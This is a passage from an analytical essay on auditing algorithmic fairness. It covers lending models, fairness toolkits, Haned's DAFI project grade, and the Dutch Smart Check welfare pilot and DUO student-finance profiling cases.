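The size of the other group matters because parity requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate. If the other group has 2,000 members, raising the rate by one percentage point adds 20 profitable loans there and one bad loan in the disadvantaged group. The bank willingly makes the bad loan, even though the borrower will probably default. Equal opportunity would be worse in this example, because the bank would lend to about 78% of the disadvantaged group and the group's average score would fall by seven points. Liu and colleagues found that either rule can do better than the other, depending on how scores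 are distributed.

In Liu and colleagues' model, a rejected applicant's score stays the same, so the model doesn't directly count the harm of being refused a loan one could have repaid. It also covers only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues also showed that parity does harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays. Haned's 50/50 intervention therefore becomes safer as prejudice in the records increases.

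Delayed effects can also favour fairness. Valdrighi and colleagues compared policies that weight fairness differently, judging each on the population it would produce. In some conditions a fairer policy ended up better for both the lender and the disadvantaged group, even though the original data showed a trade-off between them. One such policy minimises the loss of the worst-off group and never lowers any group's acceptance rate. It reduces costs if disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point would be less costly to the lender after receiving a loan than after being rejected. But when the lender measured its loss by accuracy, an apparent improvement could come from applicants becoming less creditworthy and therefore easier to classify.

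These results support Haned's call for monitoring, but they don't count against fairness interventions in general. A toolkit that analyses a single past dataset can't show the direction of the effect. The bank can learn this only by following the people it accepted and rejected.

### The case for the toolkits

Defenders can reply that toolkits were never meant to supply data or judgement. Fairlearn's user guide starts with harms to people rather than a formula. Shared open-source code also means teams don't each have to write their own metrics, and outsiders can repeat the calculation.

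In *FairnessLab*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) agree with Haned that fairness depends on context, and they present a tool built around that idea. The user must answer six questions before the tool computes anything: what the decision maker gains or loses from each outcome, what the people affected gain or lose, which groups to compare, what gives a person a claim to equal consideration, whether the aim is equality or something else (such as helping the worst-off group), and how much to give up for that aim. The tool then plots possible decision rules by fairness and by benefit to the decision maker. A city that used the same predictions to offer people help rather than to investigate them would answer differently and get a different audit.

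This answers the objection that toolkits impose a definition of fairness, but not the objection about data. According to the FairnessLab website, an audit mainly requires domain knowledge, but the user still has to upload past decisions, along with people's groups and, if the harm depends on them, the true outcomes. The tool's showcase is again COMPAS. MAI-BIAS, a newer toolkit from the EU-funded MAMMOth project, lets users load their own datasets or choose public ones that are popular in fairness research.

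A small comparison shows how much an audit's result can depend on the software. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024) trained decision trees to predict whether an American earns more than $50,000, using 1994 data from the Adult Census dataset. They then applied their own method, New York City's bias audit rule for hiring software, and the demonstration versions of AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas.

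For ethnicity, AI Fairness 360 found bias in the ratio of selection rates (1.56) but not in the difference between them (7 percentage points). Both figures describe the same two rates, which must have been roughly 13% and 20%, and the results conflict because the toolkit's demo applies a different tolerance to each measure. For gender, Aequitas failed the model on false positive rates, which it compares as a ratio, while AI Fairness 360 passed it on a measure that averages differences in error rates.

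The New York rule compares selection rates, and its finer breakdown showed that non-white women received the favourable prediction about a quarter as often as white men. The fourth method also found that the recorded incomes differed between groups even more than the predictions did, and that other features carried most of the information in gender. An auditor who looked only at the model's outputs would have missed both findings.

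The fourth method belongs to Eticas.ai, an auditing company where two of the three researchers work, so it's no surprise that it comes out best. They compared the 1994 data with recent census figures, which weakens their finding that white people are over-represented. The ratio they give for race in the New York training data, 0.369, also looks wrong, because the two toolkits' results both imply 0.64. This is also one more experiment on a public file with the sensitive attributes filled in. Galdon Clavell and colleagues assumed that an organisation would lack those attributes and the true outcomes once a model was in use, so they ran neither toolkit on the half of the data that represented real operation. They share Haned's premise, but their experiment doesn't test it.

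### What users report

Evidence on users comes mostly from interviews. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* reports the largest study discussed here, though the study dates from 2018. Only 21% of its survey respondents said their teams had tried to fix a fairness problem. Of these, 73% had tried collecting more training data, the most common method. The corrections in most toolkits, however, treat the data as fixed. The researchers recruited partly through teams whose products had attracted press coverage for bias, so their interviewees were probably more motivated than most.

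Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues concluded in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) that toolkits should do more to help people put results in context and discuss them with coworkers. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) reports that the 11 practitioners Deng's team interviewed wanted better teaching material in the tools. It also reports that 20 practitioners in an earlier study wanted support for more kinds of model and a better fit with their normal work. Aequitas's developers acknowledged in *Aequitas Flow* (2024) that gaps in existing tools made them difficult to use in practice.

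The most recent interviews suggest that better software would solve only part of the problem. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners, of whom 11 had no fairness techniques in place and 16 put functional features ahead of fairness. However, these studies record opinions and habits, and none measures whether teams with a toolkit catch more harm than teams without one.

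### How far anyone has tried the remedies

Bilgin and Haned proposed three remedies. The one that has made the least visible progress is for industry and universities to exchange realistic data without breaching confidentiality. Researchers still rely on a few public datasets. Liu and colleagues used American credit scores from 2003, and in November 2026 Valdrighi and colleagues again used credit-score data, from the American scoring company FICO.

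Their second proposal was the *bias bounty*, a payment to outsiders who find bias in a system, like the rewards software companies pay people who find security flaws. Twitter ran one in 2021 on its photo-cropping algorithm, and the winner showed that the algorithm favoured slim, young and light-skinned faces. That worked because anyone could test the algorithm with a picture. A city couldn't open its fraud model in the same way, because participants would need applicants' private records to test it properly, and publishing the model might help people evade it.

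The third was open communication between developers and stakeholders throughout a system's life. This is cheap and needs no new law, but *I think this is fair* (2025) describes people without AI expertise as still largely absent from fairness assessment. Researchers who do consult them usually don't discuss the metrics or how the model works. That seems a mistake in the welfare case. A caseworker could follow the table of investigated and uninvestigated files without any training in statistics, and might know why some of the 1,609 were never examined further.

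## How audit findings should bear on the decision to deploy

In June 2020 Haned was still writing about repair. She and Bilgin explained in a footnote to their post that they had left the wider social question aside to keep to the work of data scientists. Eight months later, announcing the webinar *Humane Conversations*, Haned and Ghebreab called it "a fundamental question" whether anyone should build or deploy "potentially biased systems" at all. AI4Europe's *Understanding and mitigating bias in AI automated systems* has the same text in the first person, so the two probably wrote it.

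The announcement doesn't call for a ban. It describes more debiasing software as "not the only solution", which still allows for some. Almost any model trained on records about people is "potentially biased", so a city can't use that phrase to decide which systems to build. Haned's later talks offer a test for deciding, but it concerns whether a system works, not whether it is fair.

### Whether the system works at all

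In a 2023 talk, Haned attacked what she calls *AI saviorism*, the belief that AI can solve social problems regardless of practical constraints. She illustrated it with a review of 62 studies on detecting COVID-19 from chest images. The review found no model fit for potential clinical use. Haned complained that advocates of responsible AI concentrate on high-risk uses and on avoiding harm and bias, with "functionality as an afterthought".

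Much of this argument comes from Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, which Haned cited in 2023 and from which she repeated a sentence word for word in 2024. Raji and colleagues examined 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and sorted the causes into four groups:

- **Impossible tasks**, such as inferring criminality from a face.
- **Engineering failures.** Idaho built a formula for limiting disability assistance after throwing out two-thirds of its records because of errors.
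- **Post-deployment failures**, which appear only when a system meets conditions its developers didn't plan for.
- **Communication failures**, as when a vendor oversells a product.

They argue that fairness research often assumes the uncorrected model is useful. Auditors of hiring tools, for example, check the ratio of selection rates between groups but rarely mention whether anyone has validated the tool's predictions. Given enough candidates, a tool that picked them at random would pass such an audit and also satisfy equal opportunity.

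American law on indirect discrimination requires a tool to predict the desired outcome adequately before a court considers whether the tool discriminates too much. The Dutch test is similar in this respect, because a fraud model that doesn't find fraud can hardly be a suitable means of fighting it.

The complaint that functionality is an afterthought was only partly fair by 2024. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) treats product functionality as a risk in its own right and reprints the taxonomy of Raji and colleagues. Haned's list of responsible AI principles from that year includes systems that "operate as expected" and are tested and monitored. Showing that a system works does not answer the webinar's question, however, since a model can find fraud efficiently and still put most of the needless investigations on one group.

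### A grade for the project

Haned's letter-grade label, DAFI, is her attempt to make organisations ask about functionality first. Someone answers a questionnaire about a proposed project, each of four indicators receives a score, and a weighted total determines a letter grade. The *DAFI* website compares the result to Nutri-Score, the letter that shoppers see on food packaging. The version of the questionnaire that Haned showed in 2023 has 22 questions:

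| Indicator | Questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 5 | Whether the business question is well defined and the project should improve an existing process |
| Feasibility | 8 | Whether the organisation has the data, tools, people, expertise and time |
| Measurability | 3 | Whether it can act on the results and measure their effect |
| Verifiability | 6 | Whether someone can check the model independently and compare its results with a ground truth |

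The best projects have "high potential", the middle ones need scoping and preparation, and Haned advises organisations to consider parking or postponing the worst. DAFI is not a fairness metric, and none of its 22 questions covers differences between groups. One does cover whether the organisation has dealt with regulatory constraints, which could include discrimination law. A lending model that wrongly rejected one group twice as often as another could still get an A.

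Haned described three uses of DAFI in detail in April 2024. In the simplest, a clothing company compared three vendors, only one of which got an A. The other two relate more directly to bias and public scrutiny.

One client was considering a tool for succession planning, which means choosing people to fill posts when their current holders leave. Haned noted a high risk of unintended bias, then gave the tool a B, with high utility but low scores for measurability and verifiability. The client debated the tool's usefulness against the risk of bias. Haned concluded that the client should rethink the internal process in which it wanted to use the tool, and assess the tool's impact before deploying it.

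The other client was a government-affiliated agency investing in AI to prevent fraud. Its existing system scored low on verifiability, and staff weighed fraud-detection targets against budget and cost. The slide has "DAFI not reported" where the grade would be. Haned advised improving the model and investing in monitoring.

That advice is hard to reconcile with a slide from the year before, where Haned gave "fraud detection automation" as her example of an impossible task. Raji and colleagues call a task impossible if no model could ever do it, so improving the model would waste money. They include predictive policing because accurate data on when and where crimes occur will never exist. Fraud records have a similar gap, but an agency can fill part of it by investigating a random sample, so Haned's 2023 label was probably too strong. Still, the agency needed the monitoring first, because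 if it couldn't verify its system, it had no good way of knowing whether a new version was better.

### What one grade can hide

Haned's public material doesn't give the weights or the boundaries between grades. If every question counted equally, and an A required 80% and a B 60%, a fraud model that failed only the question of whether its results can be compared with a ground truth would score 21 out of 22, or 95%, and get an A. A model that failed all six questions on verifiability would score 73% and get a B. Different weights would change these figures, but any simple average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Haned could prevent this by setting a minimum for each indicator, so that a project nobody can check gets the lowest grade however useful it might be.

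Haned acknowledges this danger. In her slide on limitations, she mentions "over-simplification of a process and data" and advises clients to read the indicators alongside other business measures. In the succession-planning case, she clearly based her advice on the two low scores rather than the B. She also quotes a retail chief executive who valued the closer look at data governance more than the score. DAFI therefore seems safe enough when Haned discusses the results with the client. The risk is greater when a busy director, the kind of reader labels are made for, sees only the letter.

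### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Two Dutch cases show what organisations did with audit findings, though there is no public evidence that Haned took part in either. In the first, Amsterdam says it consulted the Civic AI Lab, which Haned has co-directed, but published accounts quote only Ghebreab.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the results of a joint investigation of Smart Check by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. More than half of the city's investigations found no wrongdoing, and officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode.

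For its fairness definition the city chose the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of their whole group, one of the measures on Amsterdam's fairness tree. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on this and three other measures:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
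| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the last. On the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag them than Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers, which is unusual, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

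To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had marked 60 of 100 non-Western files as worth investigating, and 40 of 100 Western files. If each marked non-Western file counts as 50/60 of a file and each marked Western file as 50/40, both groups have a weighted total of 50 marked files. The developers also give unmarked non-Western files more weight and unmarked Western files less, so the model is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with cases worth investigating. This resembles Haned's principle of avoiding bias even where the data support it.

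The correction worked on the old data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of mistakes, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned the city of this sort of problem, for example that a correction for migrants as a whole might not protect migrant women.

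In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold set too low. More than half of the training files were marked for investigation, while caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

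Chance may account for some of the gap between women and men. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated the sexes alike. The real error rates may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had reason to want another 12 months of testing. He also conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

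In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

DAFI would probably not have stopped Smart Check earlier. The project had a clear purpose, measurable targets, available data, an explainable model and a plan for validation. Its most obvious weakness was the ground truth, because the city admitted that labelling files as worth investigating was subjective. That might have lowered its questionnaire score by one point. The questionnaire also covers whether end-users will take part in development, but the end-users of a fraud model are caseworkers, not benefit recipients. In Amsterdam, recipients had a say through the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee, which told the city in March 2022 to drop the experiment.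 The council argued that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The best argument against refusing to deploy Smart Check is that Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this a decision in itself. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents. Whether to deploy a biased model depends partly on the bias of whatever it would replace, and DAFI doesn't include a question about that either. But Smart Check had also failed to find errors better than caseworkers, so the city lost little by stopping. If the model had been clearly more accurate than the caseworkers and about equally biased, refusal would have been much harder to defend.

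### The student-finance agency DUO

Students in the Netherlands who live away from home can receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023 DUO used a simple set of rules to decide who might be claiming it falsely. The rules gave higher risk scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those who lived near their parents. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), officials visited almost 27,000 students in that period and accused almost 10,000 of fraud.

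Journalists exposed the pattern in 2023. They surveyed more than 80 lawyers and found that in 97% of cases the accused students came from migrant backgrounds, as Times Higher Education reported in *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. Students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest, so this figure couldn't establish how biased the selection was. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, acted without waiting for a better figure. He told DUO to stop using the algorithm during an investigation and to check only a random sample of students living away from home, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*.

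To establish what DUO had done, the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit used figures on migration background from the national statistics office to compare the share of students whom the rules classed as high risk. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) that the rules contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. The process had affected more than 350,000 students and gone unnoticed for over ten years. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation. In *Policy work*, Holstege credits the audit's first report with prompting the apology.

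Holstege and colleagues also tested whether they could have found the problem without data on ethnicity. Their software repeatedly divides students into clusters, each time splitting the cluster in which risk classifications vary most. It then checks on separate data whether the most unusual cluster differs from the rest. The cluster that fared worst contained more vocational students and students who lived near their parents. Education and distance from home were two of the three rules, so the clustering largely reproduced the rules. A tool like this can help an agency decide where to look, but the auditors still needed the national statistics to show whom the rules disadvantaged.

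The audit also left out some of the harm. DUO could withdraw a grant without hard evidence, sometimes after a few talks with neighbours, and it lost one in four of the court cases that students brought, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The statistics office said its figures couldn't show whether the inspections were fair. Even if DUO had selected students without bias, some would have been punished on weak evidence.

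### Whether audits legitimise bad systems

*Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts essay, argues that "responsibility without power is theater". This criticism is stronger than the charge of fairness washing because it also applies to honest audits. An organisation hires an auditor, receives a report of disparities, files it and carries on, and nobody has to correct what the auditor found. The report still helps the organisation show diligence in court, reassures its staff and gives regulators a reason to look elsewhere.

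Smart Check partly bears this out. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. When the corrected model passed the bias test, de Koning took that as permission to go on: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The test was honest, but passing it helped the city move to live applications against the advice of the Participation Council. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (July 2024) credits the council with "valuable input". *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, was last changed in September 2025. It lists the model as out of use but still claims that it treats groups more equally and selects cases better than staff do. The pilot contradicted the claim about selecting cases and cast doubt on the claim about equal treatment.

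But testing also ended the project. Groot Wassink had the authority to stop it and answered to a city council, and he said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. At DUO, it was known in 2010 that staff mainly chose vocational students with foreign-sounding surnames for home visits, according to the report discussed in Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Nobody changed the risk profile as a result. DUO had the power to act for 13 years but apparently no enforced duty to do so, and the minister intervened only after journalists published their findings.

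The essay is right about the missing duty, but wrong if it means that audits can't prevent harm. It proposes that an organisation should not deploy a system without written justification if one group's false positive rate is more than 20% above that of others. In Amsterdam's pilot, the gap between men and women was 22% on a related measure, which would exceed a 20% limit. But a gap in a small pilot that could be due to chance is a poor reason to cancel a good system. The organisation should therefore also decide in advance how many cases it needs and who will make the decision. The essay would add rights for the people affected, including the right to challenge a decision and obtain a remedy, which would have helped DUO's students more than any limit on error rates.

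Haned's proposals do not make audit findings binding. She recommended internal audits in 2023, but Raji and colleagues point out that organisations rarely disclose the results of such audits and have no obligation to. A client whose project gets a poor DAFI grade is advised to "consider" postponing it, but is free to ignore that advice.

The Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism has gone further than Haned. In 2026 it advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services and instead check people at random or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Random checks give everyone the same chance of selection, but they can be expensive. In the invented welfare city, the model found 130 faulty applications in 391 investigations. The city would need about 1,300 random investigations to find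 as many, and 1,170 of the applicants investigated would have done nothing wrong, compared with 261 under the model. The commission's advice is therefore most persuasive where a model performs as poorly as Smart Check did.

If the government insists on profiling, the commission wants it to show first that profiling is necessary and proportionate, and to test for discriminatory effects. DUO is already developing a new system to detect misuse of the grant. The education minister, Rianne Letschert, has promised an independent review before DUO introduces it, but the promise, as Erasmus Magazine reports it, doesn't cover what happens if the system fails.
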